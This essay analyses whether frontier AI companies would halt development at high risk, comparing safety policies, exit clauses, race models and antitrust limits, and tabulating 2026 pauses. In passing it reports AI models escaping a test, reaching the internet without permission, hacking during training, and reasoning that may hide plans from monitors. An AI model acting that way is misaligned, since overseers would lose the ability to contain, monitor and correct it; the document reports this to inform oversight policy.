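*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement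 in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Even a numerical trigger can leave a lot to judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in Anthropic's private report implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic has also warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterward, and has acknowledged that this has happened before.

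Anthropic's determination probably meets half of the condition for delaying when it is in the lead, because the company presumably expects to build a "highly capable" model soon, though it hasn't said which future models it means or when they will arrive. Whether it has to delay now depends mainly on whether it has clear evidence of a lead.

### What the policy requires if the risk is high

Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic's staff conclude that AI systems like the company's pose a high risk, while a careless competitor is a month behind. Neither promise to delay would apply, but Anthropic would still have some obligations.

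The company must acknowledge the risk in its next Risk Report and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it relies partly on the argument that its marginal risk is small, it must also describe the benefits of continuing, its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation, and what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision. If the argument about marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. An external review may be necessary as well, but the reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the board may decide before they finish.

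In a close race, Anthropic's policy allows it to continue despite a high estimated risk if it gives a public explanation and obtains more signatures. The extra signatures could still matter, since a board that had to approve such a report might refuse.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of abandoning many of its commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He reports that Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, advocated the changes. Karnofsky now thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

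Karnofsky's position has the advantage of candor. If Anthropic would not pause while competitors carried on, keeping the old promise would mislead employees, customers and governments. A government that believed the promise might delay passing a law because it expected the company to stop on its own.

Anthropic also kept its commitments to have a Responsible Scaling Officer and to publish changes to the policy, and it added regular Risk Reports and some external review. These measures make it easier to see when the company is taking a large risk, but they don't oblige it to stop.

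Whether the rewrite broke a promise depends partly on what the promise was. In a narrow sense, Anthropic withdrew the promise instead of breaking it. It had always called its policy a living document, it changed the text openly, and it was not caught training a model that the policy in force prohibited.

But a commitment is meant to hold even when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its promise because it expected a situation in which it paused while others moved on without strong safeguards, though it conceded in version 3.0 that this situation had "not yet arisen". Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

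The difference began to matter in practice within nine months. Since March 2025 the old policy had included a threshold for AI that could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate at which models improve, and Anthropic described something similar in its November 2026 announcement. Under the old policy, if a model crossed that threshold without the required safeguards, Anthropic would have had to stop training and deploying such models unless it used the 2024 exit clause. The definitions differ, so the old threshold might not have applied.

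Mowshowitz's criticism is therefore more useful for predicting what Anthropic will do. The original promise lasted two years and five months, and Anthropic withdrew it before it ever required a long pause. The new policy is probably a more honest description of the company's intentions, which is evidence that it would not halt.

### OpenAI's Charter and Preparedness Framework

OpenAI made a different promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

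The number in this trigger measures a competitor's progress, not danger. The clause would not apply if OpenAI were in the lead, even if it thought its own work carried a 50% risk of catastrophe. If the clause did apply, OpenAI would stop competing and help the other project continue. That could still reduce the risk by giving the leader more time for safety. But OpenAI would first have to judge that its competitor was both close to success and sufficiently careful, and a company can nearly always find some fault with a competitor's safety practices.

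In a later statement, *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could describe a halt, but it is a prediction, and OpenAI doesn't specify what would trigger one. OpenAI also says there that it will change its principles as it learns more, and will be open about doing so.

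OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more specific. The April 2025 version sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified what safeguards and security would be adequate.

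This is one of the few cases where a frontier developer has explicitly promised to halt. But OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is much higher than Anthropic's. It requires either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or progress at about five times the 2024 rate for several months, while Anthropic's requires only double the usual rate. OpenAI can also end a halt triggered this way just by deciding what the safeguards should be, although it must then put them in place to continue.

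An exit clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. If that developer had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the last condition with fairly weak ones.

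OpenAI's leaders make these decisions with advice from an internal group of experts, and a board committee supervises them and can overrule them. The same people can also change the framework.

In September 2026 OpenAI made a more demanding commitment by pausing the training of its most powerful models until it could present a safety argument. An argument made before training covers dangers that a test before release would miss, such as a model causing harm while the company uses it internally. But if OpenAI both writes and reviews the argument, it could resume training whenever it found its own argument convincing.

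### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a review of a model's safety case before general release once the model reaches a "critical capability level". This is mainly a promise to withhold a release. Google DeepMind recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and says that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. A year later, Anthropic drew a similar distinction between its own commitments and its recommendations for the industry.

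Meta makes a stronger written promise in its February 2025 framework, which commits it to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack if it cannot reduce the risk. But if a competitor's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it, and Meta can continue. That version of the framework also doesn't cover loss of control, which is a large part of existential risk.

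xAI is unusual in using numbers. In its August 2025 framework, it requires a model to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The company uses this as a safeguard against loss of control. Outsiders can run the test, which makes the commitment easier to check than a phrase such as "strong argument". But the limit applies to deploying a model, not to training it, and a system that lies 49% of the time under pressure would pass. A precise threshold can still be a lax one.

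### The Seoul commitments

All five companies had made a broader promise before any of these 2025 frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

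This promise makes no exception for competition, so a developer that was falling behind its rivals would still have to refrain from building the model. That makes the promise stronger on its face than Anthropic's current policy. The companies also promised to explain publicly how they set their thresholds.

However, each company sets its own thresholds. A company can define them in terms of particular abilities, leave out dangers that are hard to measure, or revise them later. The promise also applies to "a model or system", so a company could abandon one model and keep working on another. It would have to stop developing more capable models altogether only if it could not keep any of them within its thresholds.

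The Seoul promise is hard to reconcile with the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic might conclude that its models posed a risk above its own threshold and that it could not reduce that risk. In that case, the Seoul text would require it to stop, while its policy might let it continue on the grounds that the risk it added was small. Anthropic could argue that only the added risk counts toward its threshold, but the Seoul text doesn't clearly support that reading.

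### The statements of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI each published a statement that could, if taken literally, lead to a halt.

Amodei promised that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, and he named no exceptions. In the same sentence, he gave the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first as a reason against pausing. That reason would still apply if Anthropic came to believe safety was impossible, so he seems to be promising to stop even if others carry on. This goes well beyond Anthropic's formal policy.

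The trigger is weak because it is very hard to show that something is impossible. If Anthropic spent five years looking for a way to detect hidden aims in its models and every method failed, that would be strong evidence that the problem is difficult, but the company could still believe that a sixth year would bring a solution. More convincing evidence might come from tests in which researchers deliberately gave a series of models hidden aims, and the company's best methods missed them each time and did worse as the models improved. Amodei didn't say whether this or any other result would change his mind.

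Amodei also didn't say who "we" are. Under the policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally make the decision. He would have to recognize that he founded the company on a mistaken belief, and then act on that recognition. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice this and then stop.

In the same essay, Amodei warned against treating self-regulation by big technology companies as "a complete solution". According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he proposed a law that would let regulators block a model's training as well as its release. Until such a law exists, Anthropic judges itself. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, makes the same point about Anthropic's current training delay, which will end when the company is satisfied with its own progress.

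OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they are concerned about a more specific danger, that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

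This is not a promise to stop making AI more capable now. In the same post, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Under their proposal, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

OpenAI suggests basing these thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A lower score means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. A developer can measure perplexity during training, so a threshold could stop a run before it finishes. But the score depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so companies would need a common test. Later training and better tools can also make a model more capable without lowering its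 perplexity. OpenAI wants to use other tests alongside it.

At the first threshold, OpenAI thinks the main requirement should be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. It says models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. Its proposal suggests that development would stop if a model reached the threshold and tests showed either that the model's written reasoning no longer revealed what it was planning or that monitors often missed harmful actions. Development could continue only after the developer improved the monitoring.

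That is a much clearer trigger than Amodei's, but OpenAI has not finished it. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI gave no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Altman wrote on X that "society" will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but he didn't say how it would decide. He also expects the limits to rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. OpenAI plans to publish its own progress on perplexity. If it sets a threshold, outsiders could then see how quickly it was approaching it.

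### The promises compared

The table applies the six questions to the main commitments. Companies often revise their commitments, so each row gives the date of the text it describes. Later versions of the 2025 frameworks would replace the terms shown here.

| Commitment | Trigger | Number? | Who judges | Furthest step | Exit clause | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy when in the lead, July 2026 | A "highly capable" model, a clear lead and no strong safety argument | Yes for the rate of progress, no for the lead or the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Full pause | Ends when the lead does | Board, after consulting the Trust |
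| Amodei's statement, November 2026 | Belief that AI cannot be built safely | No | "We" | Halt | None stated | Amodei or his successor |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful competitor is close to success | Yes, as an example | OpenAI | Stops competing and helps the competitor | None stated | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A "Critical" ability | For some abilities | OpenAI's leaders, under a board committee | Halt until it has specified safeguards | A competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, under a board committee |
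| OpenAI's statement, November 2026 | Building superintelligence would mean losing human control | Proposed, but not set | Unclear | Halt before superintelligence | None stated | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | A critical capability level | Mostly no | Google DeepMind | Mainly a withheld release | Others may not adopt similar measures | Google DeepMind |
| Meta's framework, February 2025 | A model uniquely enables a catastrophic attack | No | Meta | Stops developing that model | Built into the word "uniquely" | Meta |
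| xAI's framework, August 2025 | A model lies too often on a test | Yes, half the time | xAI | Withheld release | None stated | xAI |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risk the company cannot keep below its own threshold | Each company decides | Each company | Does not develop that model | None | Each company can change its thresholds |

The most far-reaching promises tend to have the vaguest triggers. xAI's trigger is precise, but it would only lead the company to withhold a release. None of the companies has committed to stop at a stated probability of catastrophe. Altman has called a 10% chance of killing everyone unacceptable, but OpenAI did not make that figure a limit in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework or its November statement. A developer whose leaders privately accepted Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could keep every promise in the table and continue training, as long as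 they still believed they could build the next system safely.

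## Weighing the incentives to continue

The promises leave companies so much discretion that their response to a high risk will depend mainly on what they would lose by halting and what their leaders think a halt would achieve. Greenblatt weighed both in his January 2025 essay and thought companies probably would not pause if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk every year. He thought some would probably try to convince the public that the risk was real if they had clear evidence of danger.

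He was more hopeful that companies would pause if their leaders, and possibly their employees, persistently believed the risk was above 50%. In that case, he thought at least some would pause and concentrate on warning everyone else. But it might take extremely clear evidence to persuade them. He gave the example of a company that finds its next AI is far beyond human ability, has caught earlier AIs trying to escape, and sees no plausible way to fix the problem. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, so that part of the example no longer sounds far-fetched.

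### What a long pause would cost

Greenblatt's forecast depends on how long the pause would have to be. He thought a company that paused until it could make a high-assurance safety case would wait many years, because a very low risk is hard to demonstrate. By then it would have lost its place at the frontier, unless something had forced its main competitors to pause too.

The same pressure limits smaller sacrifices. A careful company that wants to stay competitive can't use its money, staff and computing power very differently from its rivals. Greenblatt therefore expected even careful companies to delay only briefly and spend a small or moderate share of their resources on safety, unless they somehow got far ahead.

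More money is at stake now than when he wrote. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Days earlier, it had reportedly filed to list its shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) linked roughly 40% of the stock market to the AI buildout.

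Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI development to that of the Boeing 737 Max. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result. Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves, as they did with new DNA techniques after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, but commercial rivals rarely do. Unlike Boeing, AI leaders talk openly about the danger, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later but doesn't reduce their commercial incentive to continue.

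Greenblatt also argued that a company that seriously intended to pause could publish its conditions for pausing and ask its employees to hold it to them. No company had done this in a way that would bind it to wait for a high-assurance safety case, and he took that as some evidence that none would wait for one.

Part of his evidence is now out of date. In January 2025, few companies had officially said that slowing down might be good, and almost none had shown a public interest in coordinating. In September 2026, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call to "pace" AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But Amodei specified that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. The change makes a joint slowdown more likely but has much less effect on the chance that one company stops alone.

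### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's leaders argue that a lone pause would be expensive and either useless or harmful. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping model training at Anthropic "wouldn't actually help anyone". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw little sense in one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

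Anthropic argued in its June 2026 essay *When AI Builds Itself* that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone could be less safe. Karnofsky had described a similar problem in his Carnegie Endowment primer, in which responsible companies may follow a standard that nobody can enforce on every company, while irresponsible ones rush ahead.

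Greenblatt agreed with this conclusion for a company notably more responsible than its rivals. He wrote that he would think less of Anthropic if he came to believe that it would pause until it could make a high-assurance safety case.

The argument is easier to test with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose a careful company's AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. The company also does safety work that its rivals copy, which cuts their combined risk to 5%. If the two risks are independent, the total is:

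1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75%

If the company pauses, it removes its own 5% risk, but its rivals lose the benefit of its safety work. The total risk is then the rivals' risk without that work. Pausing lowers the total if that risk is below 9.75% and raises it if that risk is above 9.75%. So the company should pause if the rivals' risk would be 8%, and continue if it would be 15%.

The company therefore has to cut its rivals' risk by 4.75 percentage points just to make up for the danger it adds. The more dangerous its own AI is, the more good it has to do:

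| Company's own risk | Total risk if it continues | Cut in rivals' risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95% | 0.95 points |
| 5% | 9.75% | 4.75 points |
| 20% | 24% | 19 points |

The result would change if all the systems shared a flaw and failed together. The company would then add nothing to the total risk, and pausing would be worse than continuing if its work made its rivals even slightly safer.

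However, a paused company could keep doing safety research on its existing models, at least until it ran short of money. Suppose the risk from rivals is 12% without the company's safety research, and the company can still achieve half of its usual seven-point reduction while paused. The total risk is then 8.5%, so pausing is safer after all.

There is some evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then nearly always become more interested in that practice. But nobody has shown by how many percentage points any of this reduces the risk. Amodei accepts that a company can influence others from second place, as Mowshowitz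 points out, so Anthropic might keep some of its influence if it fell behind.

### A mathematical model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied how competition affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its position in the race is:

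c − s

The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the team's safety level. Lowering s from 0.8 to 0.6 raises a team's score by 0.2 but doubles the chance of disaster if that team wins, from 20% to 40%.

Whether that is worth it depends on how much the team minds losing. In the model, a team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while a team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins and has no reason to cut its precautions.

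If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader were any safer, the second team would be able and willing to overtake it by taking more risk. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%.

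If the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same level:

s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of teams and μ is the largest possible difference in capability between them. Adding teams reduces safety, because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it loses less by cutting precautions. A larger μ increases safety, because skill is then more likely than a small cut in precautions to decide the race.

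The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1 and all capabilities are equally likely:

| What the teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | Full | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | Full | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | Half | 0% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | Half | 42% | 67% |

Extra information makes the race more dangerous in every column. Teams that know they are close also know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. A team that knows it is far ahead can be very careful, but in the model this does not offset the added danger in close races.

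### How well the model fits 2026

The close race between American companies fits the model well. Amodei puts the leading ones only a few months apart, so the leader has little time for precautions before another company catches up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier. If he is right, the danger is closer to the model's two-team case than to its five-team case.

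The companies can also test every model their rivals release but can't see the ones kept inside the company, so their knowledge of one another falls between the two extremes in the race model. Publishing test scores might make the race more dangerous by showing how close it is, but publishing safety measures could help companies trust one another. The race model doesn't cover this second effect because its teams can't make agreements.

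Enmity probably varies between AI developers and governments. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's proposal, which suggests that they consider a rival's success less bad than a disaster. Governments sounded more hostile. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

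The model's assumption of a single finish line fits AI development less well. AI companies release one model after another, and a company in second place still has customers and influence. This could change if AI sped up AI research so much that a lead of a few months kept growing. A company would then lose much more by falling behind, and the assumption would be more realistic.

The model also assumes that a team's capability does not depend on what the others do. In practice, companies that are behind learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy techniques that have already worked, or buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

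Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to figures from the research group Epoch that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while. Amodei gives a range of six to 12 months, according to Mathur.

The American lead over China might be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not benefit from following American ones. This estimate is based mainly on computing power. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, which alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation seems to cut that lead by about half.

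If American companies kept new models from the public for six more months, Chinese companies would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American training would shrink the lead more, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect American companies to lose it. These estimates are uncertain, partly because good evidence on distillation is scarce. Anthropic and OpenAI have also introduced defenses against distillation. If these work, Chinese companies will learn less from American models, so delaying a release will slow those companies down less.

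Competition with China is therefore a weak reason to reject a joint delay of a few months by all American companies, but a better reason to reject a halt lasting many years. For a company considering a pause on its own, the more urgent problem is the American rival a few months behind.

### A pause as a warning

*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rivals and governments would react to a lone pause, whereas the case against one assumes they would barely react. In its scenario, Anthropic stops capabilities work for three months, puts all its resources into safety, lets outsiders verify this, and asks others to join. According to the post, Altman and Hassabis have both said things like "if the others stop, we would stop too", so they would face enormous pressure to follow.

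The post's best evidence is Anthropic's earlier decision to delay releasing its model Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. The head of Germany's information security agency responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. The post describes this call as unexpected and attributes much of the reaction to Anthropic's willingness to give up revenue.

A warning is more credible when the company making it sacrifices a lot to do so. Anthropic gave up little by calling for a pause option in June, and the call came just after the reported share filing, which gave skeptics an obvious reason to suspect marketing. A company that stopped training its next model could lose a large part of its value, so marketing would be an unlikely motive.

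But people also need to know what they are being warned about. In *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate history*, a fictional news report on LessWrong, Anthropic pauses after saying only that its safety methods are "not yet adequate", and five countries quickly issue a joint statement. Several readers found this implausible. One compared it with the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Altman in 2023, when the board gave only a vague explanation. This reader argued that a company has to show powerful people the evidence if it wants them to do something unusual.

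Another reader, Thomas Kwa, sketched a version he found more realistic. Anthropic has a two-month lead and discovers that its best model is misaligned. It first tries fixes that take few resources, then ones that take more, while losing perhaps $2 billion in value a day. After a month of failures, everyone is eager to release a version whose test results are inconclusive. If Amodei chooses to pause instead, the company asks METR and Britain's AI Security Institute to check its evidence, shows it to competitors, and takes it to Congress. The warning might work in this story because outsiders can confirm that no known technique solves the problem. But the company would also have many chances to talk itself into continuing.

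The worked example can help judge whether such a warning is worth the risk. If the rivals' uncut risk is 15%, pausing looks worse than continuing, which carries a 9.75% risk. Pausing would break even if it had a 35% chance of making all the rivals stop too, which would remove their risk. If the uncut risk is 11%, pausing breaks even at a chance of about 11%.

One commenter on the first LessWrong post called a pause by one company a one-time move with a "very low chance" of leading to a global pause. Another thought it would work better later, when more researchers at other companies are worried. Waiting for more support makes sense, but a company could give that reason for continuing at every stage until it is too late.

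### Why every company can use the same excuse

As Felstead notes, a company that considers itself more careful than its competitors will conclude that it should keep going, and its competitors can reason the same way. They may all be sincere, but at most one of them can be the most careful.

Company leaders are also poor judges of their own prudence. Greenblatt expected them to be more optimistic than he was about how responsibly their companies would be run, since they would be running them. They also have a great deal of money at stake. A fairly small error in their estimates can reverse the decision. Suppose a company estimates its own risk at 5% and expects that continuing would cut its rivals' risk from 12% to 5%. It continues, because it expects a total risk of 9.75% rather than the 12% it would expect if it paused. If its own risk is really 10%, the total is 14.5%, and it should have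 paused.

The argument also assumes that the company's actions don't affect its rivals' risk. Mowshowitz objects that when Anthropic races toward superintelligence to set a good example, it encourages others to race too. Competitors can also learn from its models, as ChinaTalk's account of drafting suggests. If Anthropic's own progress had raised its rivals' uncut risk from 9% to 15%, and a pause could undo this, the correct comparison would be between 9.75% if it continued and 9% if it paused, which would make the pause slightly safer.

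Pausing alone may not always be right. Continuing would be safer if an honest outside assessor found that a company's presence reduced the risk from its rivals by ten percentage points and added only two. But the company shouldn't make that assessment itself, and no company has published one with numbers.

### Pausing together

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, supported company safety policies but didn't consider voluntary action enough. He argued that some companies would not adopt good policies, that those that did would lack proper oversight, and that the public should demand more safety than companies are likely to offer. He thought very good policies, alongside international regulation, might reduce the risk tenfold. Even then, he thought it reasonable to object that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible".

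He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in Western countries alone. Like Karnofsky, he worried that progress would be faster afterward if chip production continued, and he thought work might move to countries with weaker rules. A lasting global pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further, though he expected it to be difficult and costly. He also wanted governments to require better protection before developers trained larger models. This requirement would often cause temporary pauses without a general ban.

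*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how developers could stop together. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it and pauses work on similar models. Other developers receive a warning and pause work on their own similar models. They resume only after someone has investigated the danger, put precautions in place, and shown that the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

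This removes much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, since the company that finds the problem doesn't have to stop alone. But Alaga and Schuett left open what counts as failing a test and which models are similar enough to pause. A company that wanted to continue could dispute both. It might also avoid testing thoroughly for dangerous abilities, unless someone else ran the tests.

Their paper describes four versions of the scheme. Felstead explains how each would fare under American antitrust law, which protects competition:

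| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They have promised one another | High |
| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test still limits another's products |
| Legal requirement | The law orders them to | Mostly disappears |

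A joint pause could violate the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including many agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A joint pause looks much like one of these. The features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also be evidence of an illegal agreement.

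Safety may not be a good defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as contrary to the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an argument based on catastrophic risks to the public. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

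The law is an obstacle to an agreement, but it doesn't excuse a company for failing to pause alone, and companies are free to ask for the law to be changed. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explain when a safety pause would be acceptable. The cleanest solution would be for Congress to require pauses at specified thresholds. Amodei has acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

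An international pause would also need verification. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wants companies to be able to check that nobody is using a slowdown to "jump ahead in secret". Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) says verification research is useful but the hard part is getting rival states to commit. The project bases this warning partly on its own failed effort to promote an international body to identify the sources of cyberattacks.

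### What would make a halt more or less likely

Clear evidence that a company can share would probably help most. It could convince the company's own leaders, give rivals a reason to stop, and make it harder to dismiss a pause as publicity. Christiano thought that with a good enough understanding of the risk, there was perhaps a 50% chance that the world could hold off on AI development for many years.

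So far the evidence about risk has been unclear. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company in this position can keep asking for better evidence while it continues to train models.

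A company's incentive to continue also depends on the size of its lead. A company a year ahead could stop for several months and still be first, while a company a month ahead would lose its position almost immediately. Even a long lead would not be enough for a halt of many years, which would require rivals to stop as well or the company's leaders to accept falling behind.

A halt would also become more likely if companies could verify one another's pauses and the law allowed them to agree on one. It would become less likely if another careless developer reached the frontier, if governments treated AI mainly as a contest to win, or if AI made research so fast that a company could lose the race by delaying a few weeks.

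## Checking when companies have actually stopped

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back a product or stopped some training without first getting their rivals to do the same, although competition should make it hard for a company to stop alone for even a few weeks. Their conduct is better evidence of how they would handle a high risk than their promises are, because a company gives up much more by stopping than by promising to stop.

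Several of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward for success. The model practices in environments, such as an isolated computer where it can write and run code. A model that can act this way can do damage before its developer releases it.

| Case (2026) | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long | Cost, as the company described it | Who outside could check | Step on the ladder |
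|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos, February to June | The model's hacking ability | General release | Use by partners in cyber defense | About four months | A "significant chunk" of its lead | Customers, but only for the release | Withheld release |
| OpenAI's internal use of its models, from July | The attack on Hugging Face | Research tasks in which models could run code or reach the internet | Other internal use | Partly restored by late August | "Great cost and delays" for this and the August measures | Nobody named | None |
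| OpenAI's training, August | The same attack, and the hacking ability of a new model, Astra | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run | Smaller runs, most research, products | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | As above | The White House knew of the release delay | Delayed run |
| Anthropic's training environments, summer | Came amid hacks by Claude during tests | Higher-risk environments and outside cyber tests | Other training | Several weeks | Not stated | Nobody named | Delayed run, in part |
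| Meta's Muse, disclosed on 15 September | Safety and security work | Launch | Not stated | "Several months" | Not stated | Unclear | Withheld release |
| OpenAI's training, 20 September to 1 October | A model got onto the internet without permission | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Security testing, work on weaker models | 11 days | Not stated | Nobody named | Delayed run, with a safety condition for restarting |
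| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Unauthorized behavior and researchers' concerns | Release | Sale of earlier models | No end date given | Not stated | Customers | Withheld release |
| Anthropic's next model, announced on 30 November | A higher safety standard that Anthropic set itself | Pretraining, and general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research, existing products | At least six weeks for pretraining | "Costly delays" | Nobody outside saw the original date | Delayed run and withheld release |

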